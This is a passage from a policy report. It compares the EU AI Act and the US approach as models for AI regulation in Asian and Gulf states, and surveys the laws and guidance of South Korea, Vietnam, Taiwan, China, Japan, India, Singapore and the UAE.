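# Should Asian and Gulf states copy the EU AI Act or a US-style light touch?

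## What the EU AI Act and the US approach consist of

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and is risk-based, with heavier duties for uses of AI that legislators judged more dangerous. The United States has no comparable federal law. The federal government relies on existing statutes, voluntary standards and agency powers, an approach usually called light touch.

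Governments in Asia and the Gulf are deciding whether to follow the EU or US approach or design their own. The choice looked simpler in 2024, when the EU had just finished its AI Act. Since then, South Korea has brought a comprehensive AI law into force, the EU has postponed the central part of the Act, and US senators have begun drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of an AI model.

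### The EU Act, part by part

The Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These include chatbots and credit-scoring programs. Most duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system and markets it under its own name. Lighter duties fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. The Act does not cover military and national-security systems, or AI that exists solely for scientific research.

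Article 5 bans some practices outright. The original eight include social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person.

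High-risk AI is the category below the banned uses. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, credit scoring, education, border control and the courts. A provider may still conclude that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must then document that judgment and register the system. The European Commission later tried to drop the registration duty and failed, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

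Suppose a company in Seoul wants to sell CV-screening software to an employer in Germany. Once the high-risk rules apply, before the sale it will have to set up a risk-management process, examine its training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the software so that a person can oversee and override it. It must also test the software for accuracy and security. It then carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets these requirements. Providers of hiring software do this themselves; independent assessors are required mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need third-party certification. The company then signs a declaration, attaches the CE marking and enters the system in an EU database.

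After the sale, the company must monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days. The German employer must put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

The EU AI Act can apply to a company in Seoul. Article 2, reproduced in its current form in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that put systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must also appoint a representative in the EU.

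Transparency duties apply across these categories. Chatbots must make clear that the user is dealing with a machine, generative systems must mark their output in a way software can detect, and deployers must disclose deepfakes.

The Act treats general-purpose AI models separately because a model that can do many tasks has no single use to classify. Their providers must document the model, give information to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also run evaluations (including adversarial tests), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model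 that falls below the compute threshold.

Fines come in tiers, and for large firms the ceiling in each is the higher of two figures:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice
- €15 million or 3% for breach of most other duties, including those on general-purpose models
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information

For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure is the ceiling.

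### What the 2026 amendment changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the legal-technology company HaystackID. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III were due to begin.

Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the Seoul company's software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, which turn phrases like "appropriate accuracy" into something an engineer can test. Orrick also notes that a stand-alone system that reaches the market before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk requirements unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although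 systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that sells early could therefore serve private customers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
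| Two new bans; machine-readable marking by older generative systems | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The new bans cover systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. According to Lewis Silkin, a provider is also liable if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable technical precautions, so the bans could cover ordinary image generators with poor safeguards as well as purpose-built "nudifier" apps.

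The Omnibus was only a partial retreat. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that nothing already in force was rolled back. The amendment also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. But it delayed the high-risk chapter, which is the part most people have in mind when they talk about copying the Act. A government that enacted that chapter today would impose duties on hiring, lending and medical AI that firms in Europe do not yet have to meet, and it would have no European enforcement record from which to learn what those duties cost or prevent.

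### The US approach

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes the US federal approach as a mixture of executive policy, existing agency authority, technical standards and procurement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed agencies to act on AI safety, security and civil rights, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, contains more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, government adoption and international policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still maintains its AI Risk Management Framework, which covers much of the same ground as the EU's high-risk duties but carries no penalty for companies that ignore it.

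If the Seoul company sold its CV-screening software to an employer in Ohio, no federal AI law would require an assessment before the sale. The employer would still have to obey civil-rights law, and a rejected applicant could sue for discrimination. The American system relies more on lawsuits and agency action after harm has occurred, so it depends on people being able to discover the harm and afford to pursue a claim.

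Binding rules specific to AI come mostly from the states. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million.

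The EU and US approaches differ less on frontier models than on everyday uses of AI such as hiring and credit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found four measures common to the US state bills and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The two differ mostly in scope, with the EU covering more models and counting large-scale manipulation and rights violations among the risks, while the state bills concentrate on mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. For everyday uses, US federal law has no counterpart to the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems.

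The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws. Its main tool would be pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state law with federal law. The first attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. A December 2025 executive order then set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override those laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the plan would also shield developers from lawsuits and avoid creating a new regulator.

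In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by the developer xAI against Colorado's AI Act, which targets discrimination by high-risk systems and is the closest American equivalent to the EU AI Act's chapter on such systems. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the only state AI law Trump singled out in his December order. xAI also challenged a California law on disclosing training data. A district court refused to suspend that law, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

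The federal light touch has begun to change. CSIS traces the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered requiring a review before release, but in June it settled for an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access. The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September. Later that month the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord. The vice president presented them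 as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

The US government still exercises power over AI under its light-touch approach. CSIS notes that on 12 June 2026 the government used an export-control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. That matters more than the voluntary framework to a Gulf or Asian government that buys American AI.

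Several proposals in Congress would go further than the White House. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would write much of SB 53 into federal law, require independent audits of large developers and suspend state laws on model development for three years. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI. The Senate version would be stronger. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, negotiators want developers to owe a duty of care against catastrophic risks and the government to be able to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. That draft would also override state AI laws. No text was public at the time, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

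This makes the US model awkward to copy. A country that adopts only the federal part gets the voluntary standards without the state laws that contain most of the binding rules. It may also lack the civil-rights law and active courts that the federal approach depends on.

### What a state can copy

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. In the de facto Brussels effect, firms apply EU rules elsewhere because meeting one standard is cheaper than meeting several. For example, the Seoul company builds one version of its software to EU requirements and sells it in Jakarta too. In the de jure Brussels effect, other governments write EU-like rules into their own law. The extent of each effect in AI, and of American pressure against it, varies by country.

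A government that legislates can adopt only parts of the Act. Six features can be separated fairly easily, and they differ greatly in what they require of the adopting state.

- Definitions cost almost nothing. The Act's definition of an AI system stays close to that of the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies, so a country can adopt similar wording without taking on any of the European duties.
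- Risk tiers are a drafting technique. A legislature can keep the principle of heavier duties for more dangerous uses and write a much shorter list than Annex III, or set its compute threshold at the Californian level.
- Bans can take effect early, because most of them do not wait on technical standards. The EU's own applied six months after the Act entered into force. They still need an authority willing to investigate, which may be the police or another arm of the government that passed the law.
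- Checks before sale are the expensive part. They require standards, trained officials and, for some products, accredited testing bodies. The EU has all the machinery of its single market and still fell behind schedule here.
- Reach over foreign providers takes one sentence to enact. It works if those providers want the market badly enough to comply, or have assets or a representative within the regulator's grasp.
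- Penalties can be a share of worldwide turnover, as in the EU, or a fixed sum, as in California. A small fixed fine may weigh on a local start-up and mean very little to a company the size of Google.

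## What South Korea, Vietnam, Taiwan and China have made binding

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU AI Act, it is risk-based and covers the whole economy. Its rules for hiring, lending and medical AI already apply, while the EU's equivalents do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. But the Korean government has put off nearly all enforcement, and the largest fine is too small to matter much to a big company.

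Vietnam also has a comprehensive AI law in force. Taiwan's new law mostly sets duties for government ministries, and China regulates one technology at a time.

### The Korean Act's three tracks

The Act places its duties on "AI business operators", meaning firms that develop and provide AI and firms that offer products or services built on another company's AI. The law firm Cooley points out that neither group corresponds to the EU's providers or deployers. The Act also applies to foreign firms whose systems affect users or markets in Korea.

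High-impact AI carries the most duties. A system is high-impact if it operates in a listed area and could significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including drinking water, medical devices, transport, police use of biometric data, and judgments about people such as hiring and loan screening. The government can add others by decree.

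The operator of a high-impact system must manage its risks, be able to explain its results, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records of these measures. The Act encourages but does not require operators to assess the effect on basic rights, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table*. The Seoul company that sells CV-screening software would have these duties when selling to a Korean employer, but it would not need the EU's conformity assessment, CE marking or database entry.

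South Korea requires firms to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative AI and to label what it produces. Sound, images and video that people could mistake for the real thing need a clear notice. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, a logo or pop-up may be enough while the content stays inside a chatbot or game. Content that users can download or share needs a clearer label.

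The third set of duties covers the safety of very large models. The compute threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and the criteria also include state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on basic rights. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act.

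Before launch, a firm decides for itself whether its system is high-impact. If it cannot tell, it can ask the ministry for a formal answer. The ministry has also published guidelines and runs a help desk through a software industry association. A foreign company with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it passes any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of one million Korean users a day.

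### What Korea borrowed and what it left out

South Korea followed the EU in adopting one law for all sectors, with risk tiers, transparency duties and reach over foreign firms. Unlike the EU's Act, the Korean Act bans no uses of AI, though other Korean laws prohibit some. For example, Lee (2026) notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that making a sexually explicit deepfake in order to distribute it can bring five years in prison.

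Most of South Korea's AI Basic Act is about promoting AI. The official list of articles from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026) has 17 on developing the technology and the industry, and six on operators' duties. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, the labour researcher 양 (2025) describes the law as a mix of the European and American approaches that leans towards promotion.

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) explains this mix as a political bargain. Officials wanted a legal basis for supporting the industry, and they accepted some regulation to win over civic groups and progressive lawmakers. The civic groups did not get the EU-style bans they wanted, but they fought a clause that would have let companies launch first and face regulation later. In 2023, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting that clause, and parliament eventually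 did.

Park also argues that the ministry chose a law covering all sectors partly to extend its own authority. The part of the ministry that handles AI grew out of a telecoms regulator, and it was competing with other ministries to control a technology they all used. Park is not neutral, because he advised the ministry against the EU approach in 2021 and later took a role with the presidential AI strategy council.

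The ministry then narrowed the Act through its decree and guidelines. According to Park, it moved deployers from the group that owes duties to the "users" whom the Act protects. So when an employer buys CV-screening software, the vendor owes its duties mainly to the employer, although the rejected applicant may have more to lose. CCIA (2025), an American technology lobby, had objected to the same part of the draft. It wanted separate duties for developers and deployers, and a definition of "user" limited to the person who finally receives the product or service. The strategy council has since told the ministry to correct these flaws.

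### Two cases compared

For a company with €1 billion in annual turnover that breaches the duties for high-risk AI, the EU's maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or €30 million. That is roughly 1,700 times Korea's maximum of 30 million won, about €17,000 at the exchange rates Lee uses.

The Korean fine is also harder to incur. Cooley lists fines for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection. Poor oversight and missing records are not on the list, so the ministry would first have to order the company to fix the problem, and could fine it only for not complying. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. A suspension could cost the company far more than €17,000, but if it ignored the order, it would again risk a fine of no more than 30 million won.

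Neither fine is a realistic threat yet. The EU's high-risk duties have not started, and the Korean ministry is deferring fines and investigations until at least January 2027, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations.

The second case is a bank that builds its own model to screen loan applications. In the EU, credit scoring is high-risk, and a firm that develops a system for its own use counts as a provider. From December 2027 the bank will have to check its data, test and document the model, supervise it in use and tell applicants about it. Rejected applicants can then ask what part the model played. A model already in use by that date is exempt from the high-risk requirements unless the bank changes it substantially.

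In Korea the bank may be able to argue that it has no duties, even though loan screening is on the list of high-impact uses. The lawyer Kang Ji-won described the problem at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, as ZDNet Korea reported (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The Act applies to firms that "provide" AI or services that use it, and the bank could say that it provides loans and uses the model only internally. It would then not have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them, and applicants who do not know are unlikely to challenge the result.

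Kang did not conclude that banks are exempt, and asked for wording that clearly rules this out. Kang also found it unclear whether the high-impact category includes insurance pricing, automated investing, or personnel decisions other than hiring. If an employee approves loans after looking at an AI score, someone still has to work out how much the score influenced the decision to determine whether the system is high-impact.

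Big business has the opposite worry. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes to the Act (박, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). It complained, among other things, that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for outside customers. The lawyer 이 writes in a guide for companies (2026, *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*) that a firm does not become an operator merely because its staff use AI internally, for example to summarise documents. Ten months after the Act took effect, companies still could not be sure how it treated their internal systems.

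### Too weak or too burdensome?

The privacy lawyer Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, calls the Act "largely an empty shell". The fines are small and postponed, the ministry declined to add to the list of high-impact uses, and the compute threshold will cover very few models. Min expects meaningful oversight to come from Korea's data-protection law, which a stronger agency enforces. Min was writing about the draft decree of September 2025, but the final rules kept the high threshold and still postponed the fines.

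Lee illustrates the limits of the AI Basic Act with xAI's model Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. The Act would have required a watermark on those images, with a fine of up to 30 million won if it was missing, but it gave the victims no protection.

Many companies have the opposite complaint. In December 2025 Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI startups, and 98% did not feel ready to comply. The ministry had not yet issued its final decree and guidelines, so the result may partly reflect the lack of guidance.

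The Washington think tank ITIF argues that the duties are badly designed. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* warns that the definition of an AI system could cover statistical models in a spreadsheet. It also argues that watermarks are fragile, that training compute is a poor guide to risk, and that the high-impact rules reward paperwork. ITIF wants each ministry to set measurable results for AI in its own field, such as medicine or finance, and the Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science to design tests of whether systems achieve them. That would bring in more expertise, but one institute would have to design tests for very different fields.

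A €17,000 fine under the Act gives a large platform little reason to comply, while a startup may have to pay a lawyer just to learn whether the Act applies to it. Lee recommends higher fines and a phased timetable for enforcing them. Higher fines would make large firms take the Act more seriously, but small firms that misjudged whether it applied to them would also pay more, unless the ministry first settled who is covered.

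### How Korea is changing its law

The first amendments to South Korea's AI Basic Act promote AI. Parliament passed them in December 2025, before the Act took effect, and the main part of the amendments began to apply on 21 July 2026. Public bodies must now give AI products priority consideration when they buy, and the state can help some people pay for AI services. The list of changes in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) contains no new safety duties for AI companies.

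Members of parliament have since proposed bills to tighten or loosen the law, introducing nine between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security, and another would add job assignment and personnel management to the high-impact list. A third would drop the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction.

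On 6 November, South Korea's presidential AI strategy committee decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before they propose new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Members of the current parliament had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years.

The committee made an exception for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover, and left room for a separate law on AI data centres. It prefers clearer rules for business to additional duties, and this approach would allow the ministry to close the gap that Kang described. It also promised quick legislation if AI misuse endangers people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it. On 16 November the government said it would adjust the Act to help companies innovate, ZDNet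 Korea reported.

### Vietnam

Vietnam is the other Asian country that Park lists as having a cross-sector AI law. Its National Assembly passed Law No. 134/2025/QH15 on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk.

Vietnam's AI law replaced the AI provisions of a broader act on the digital technology industry that had come into force on 1 January, so companies there had to learn a second set of AI rules after two months.

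Park concludes from Korea's example that countries that want a milder version of the EU Act should keep the duties of developers and deployers separate, gain flexibility through international standards rather than vague duties, and regulate AI systems separately from the products and services built on them.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Basic Act took effect on 14 January 2026, the day the president promulgated it. The official text, 總統府's *人工智慧基本法* (2026), has 20 articles and no fines. It mainly imposes duties on the government. One of the few provisions that apply directly to products requires a warning on those the authorities classify as high-risk.

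The Act leaves open how far Taiwan will go towards EU-style regulation. Article 16 requires the Ministry of Digital Affairs to develop a risk classification that fits international standards. The authorities for each sector must then write risk-based rules where they are needed. Article 17 requires the government to establish who is liable for high-risk AI and to provide for remedies, compensation or insurance. Research is exempt until someone tests it in real conditions or offers it as a product.

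Under Article 11, if rules on AI conflict with other rules, officials must give priority to new technologies and services, as long as doing so respects the Act's basic principles, which include privacy and non-discrimination. For example, if the financial regulator restricted AI in lending, a bank could cite Article 11 to argue that the restriction should yield to a conflicting rule, and a rejected borrower could cite non-discrimination in response.

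The practical effect of Taiwan's Act will depend on sector rules. Ministries have two years, until January 2028, to bring their regulations into line with the Act. Until then, Taiwan has a risk-based framework but few specific duties for companies.

### China

China has no single AI statute. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, works with other agencies to issue binding rules for particular technologies. Park lists four main sets:

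| Subject | In force from |
|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 |
| "Deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes | 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI services | 15 August 2023 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | 1 September 2025 |

In China, companies whose recommendation services can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the regulator. The generative AI rules extend this duty to chatbots and similar services that can influence public opinion, which must also pass a security assessment. The labelling rules require AI-generated content to carry both a label people can notice and a marker in the file's metadata.

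China's rules also help the state control speech. Providers of generative AI must keep their output in line with "core socialist values" and must not produce content that the state considers a threat to its authority. The EU Act and the Korean Act contain no comparable political test. Another government could copy the filing or labelling rules without this test, but it would have to decide what its regulator should look for in the filings.

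The main advantage of the Chinese method is speed. The generative AI rules took effect less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models. But each set of rules covers only one technology, so a bank's loan-screening model may fall outside all four.

Chinese scholars drafted a comprehensive AI law in 2024, but Park considered its adoption unlikely. In November 2026 the Chinese government pledged to speed up AI legislation, which could mean a single statute or more rules like the current ones.

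## How Japan, India, Singapore and the Gulf states govern AI without an EU-style law

Japan has an AI statute, but it imposes almost no duties on companies. India, Singapore, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have no comprehensive AI law. All five mainly aim to develop and adopt AI. They rely mostly on soft law, meaning official guidance, codes and frameworks that create no legally enforceable duties.

Companies in these countries still face some rules they cannot safely ignore. Most come from laws on subjects other than AI, or from officials who control something the companies need.

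| Country | Main AI instruments | What can put pressure on a private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Promotion Act and guidelines | Official investigation, bad publicity, government contracts |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | IT rules for online platforms |
| Singapore | Model frameworks and AI Verify | Election and data-protection law |
| UAE | National strategy and ethics principles | Data rules in Dubai's financial free zone, central bank licences |
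| Saudi Arabia | Ethics principles and Responsible AI Policy | Data-protection law |

### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. The Cabinet Office says Japan passed it because the country was behind in developing and using AI and because many people were worried about the risks. The Act set up an AI Strategy Headquarters of all cabinet ministers, led by the prime minister, to draft a national basic plan. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025 and the second in July 2026.

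Only one of the 28 articles in Japan's AI Act is really addressed to companies, according to *日本の AI 法制* by the law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026). Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures. Article 16 lets the government gather information, analyse cases in which improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance or advice. The government may also publish its findings, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this "name and shame" and lists no other sanction.

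Suppose an employer in Osaka buys the Seoul company's CV-screening software, and the software marks down women. The Japanese government could investigate, advise the employer to stop and make the case public, but it could not fine anyone under Japan's AI Act. It would have even less power over the Korean vendor, because the Act mainly covers domestic firms. A rejected applicant would have to rely on other Japanese law.

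Japan's practical advice on AI is in its guidelines. The AI Strategy Headquarters adopted a general set under Article 13 in December 2025, and a more detailed set for businesses reached version 1.2 in March 2026. In August, the government issued further principles urging companies, including overseas firms that offer AI in Japan, to disclose their training data, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026).

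Japan chose this approach after an expert panel reported in December 2024. The panel agreed that AI risks were growing, and wanted the government to be able to investigate serious problems and ask domestic and foreign companies for information. But it warned that too much regulation could hold back innovation, and concluded that legal rules should cover only problems companies could not be expected to deal with voluntarily, as Jiji Press (2024) reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備*. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* sets the goal of making Japan the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use AI.

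Japanese guidance may have more force than its legal status suggests. An expert on Japan interviewed for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". As an example, the expert described ministry guidance on screening telecoms suppliers on national-security grounds. It named no supplier, but everyone knew which one the ministry meant.

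This is the view of one anonymous expert, and it does not show how often companies comply. Government purchasing puts more concrete pressure on companies. Under a 2026 guideline, suppliers of generative AI to the state must pass checks before release and again after a major model update. Companies that do not sell to the government can ignore the guideline.

### Japan's planned penalties

Japan is preparing to add penalties to the Act. A government working group began reviewing it on 28 October 2026. Some members said Article 16 worked only in part. It refers to violations that have already happened, so they questioned whether officials could use it to demand reports when harm was likely but had not yet happened.

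The group's draft of 11 November would apply new legal duties only to AI above a certain level of capability, and only to specified risks, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* on the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else. Providers of the most capable AI would have to take safety measures and report to the government. Officials could first recommend changes and then order them.

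A later outline of Japan's bill to revise its AI law names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks as the risks. It limits penalties to companies that disobey an order or fail to report, and it covers foreign providers, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). A government panel presented an outline of the bill on 27 November, and the government wants to submit it to parliament soon, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

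The plan looks more like California's law on frontier models than the EU's chapter on high-risk AI. It would not cover the CV-screening software in Osaka. The group has not decided how capable a model must be for the law to apply. It considered the compute thresholds used by the EU and California. One objection was that capable models will need less computing power in future, so the law should also use tests of what a model can do.

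A separate Japanese government council is also discussing how to remove regulations that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, and plans to make recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

### India

India published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They argue against a standalone AI law for now, on the grounds that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime already cover many of the harms AI can cause. The government can amend those laws where it finds gaps.

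The guidelines recommend, for example, that a person approve critical actions before an autonomous system takes them. They also propose a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report to it without penalty, which is meant to encourage them to admit more mistakes. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions and found no other that left out penalties for this reason.

A committee on AI in finance took a similar approach, recommending independent audits, adversarial testing and tolerance toward firms that report problems in good faith. These are still proposals, and banks do not have to follow them.

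India does regulate online platforms. In February 2026 it amended its IT rules to cover AI-generated content. Platforms must label synthetic images, audio and video, and in most cases they have three hours to remove unlawful material after an official or court order, down from 36. A platform that fails to act can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what its users post, which could cost a large platform far more than a fixed fine.

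The amended rules also require platforms to report material to the authorities if another law makes reporting the offence compulsory. They do not cover the developer of the model that made the material, unless that developer also runs a platform, and they would not cover CV-screening software.

India's other firm duty requires organisations to report listed cybersecurity incidents, including AI-assisted attacks, to CERT-In, the national cyber-emergency team, within six hours. That duty would not cover a biased hiring model either.

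### Singapore and ASEAN

Singapore has published detailed advice on AI since 2019, when it released its first Model AI Governance Framework. It added a framework for generative AI in 2024. AI Verify, a testing framework with its own software, lets companies check their systems against a set of principles and test them with specific attacks. A 2026 starter kit serves a similar purpose for products built on language models.

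In January 2026 Singapore issued a voluntary framework for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. It advises companies to limit what an agent can do and which data it can reach, make particular people responsible for it, and test and monitor it. If the Seoul company turned its software into an agent that rejected applicants and emailed them, the framework would suggest points at which a person should approve the decision.

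The advice sometimes omits details a company would need. The generative AI framework recommends reporting serious incidents but sets no threshold for what counts as serious. It also proposes a basic set of safety tests, with official accreditation of testers to follow.

Singapore's binding AI rules are few and narrow. Schwab and colleagues count 13 instruments, three of them binding. A 2024 election law, for example, bans realistic fake content showing candidates saying or doing things they did not. The general data-protection law also applies when AI systems use personal data.

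Singapore combines these frameworks with heavy public spending. Prabhakar and colleagues report that it has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years and S$150 million to help businesses get computing power, and that it aims to have 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028. Singapore wants companies to adopt AI quickly, and free tests and templates make that easier for firms without their own specialists.

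Singapore's ideas have spread through ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. ASEAN's Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which ministers endorsed in February 2024, closely follows Singapore's first framework. A supplement on generative AI came out in 2025. The guide recommends that companies assess their own risks and decide how much human involvement each use needs. Unlike the EU Act, it has no bans, no fixed list of high-risk uses and no fines.

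ASEAN could not easily have copied the EU, because it works by consensus and has no parliament that can pass laws for its members, whose incomes and legal systems differ widely. The guide leaves members free to go further, as Vietnam has done.

### The Gulf states

The UAE's federal AI policy consists mainly of strategies and ethics principles. Its national strategy aims for AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in additional growth by 2031. On 14 June 2026 the government announced a single authority for AI and data, which merges the national AI office, the data office and the digital-government arm of the telecoms regulator.

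The new authority's power over private companies is still unclear. Schwab and colleagues list the authority among the few specialised AI bodies with enforcement powers, but the tasks described in Global Government Forum's *UAE creates dedicated artificial intelligence and data authority* (2026) mostly concern public services and compliance by federal bodies.

The UAE's federal authority for AI and data could make the biggest difference in data protection. The UAE passed a federal data-protection law in 2021, but when the law firm Morgan Lewis wrote *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), the government had not issued the rules needed to apply the law or clearly assigned a regulator to enforce it against private firms. Morgan Lewis reports that market participants expect the authority to do both.

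The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own civil and commercial laws, has stricter rules. Its data regulations set conditions on the commercial use of autonomous systems that process personal data, and a 2026 framework provides for independent certifiers to check these systems. Schwab and colleagues found no other binding provisions in the UAE on the areas of general-purpose AI they studied.

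In its 2026 guidance, the UAE's central bank tells licensed financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The guidance is soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications therefore has a strong reason to comply, and will probably demand the necessary evidence from its supplier. The central bank has no such leverage over an employer that uses AI to screen job applicants, because the employer doesn't need a licence from it.

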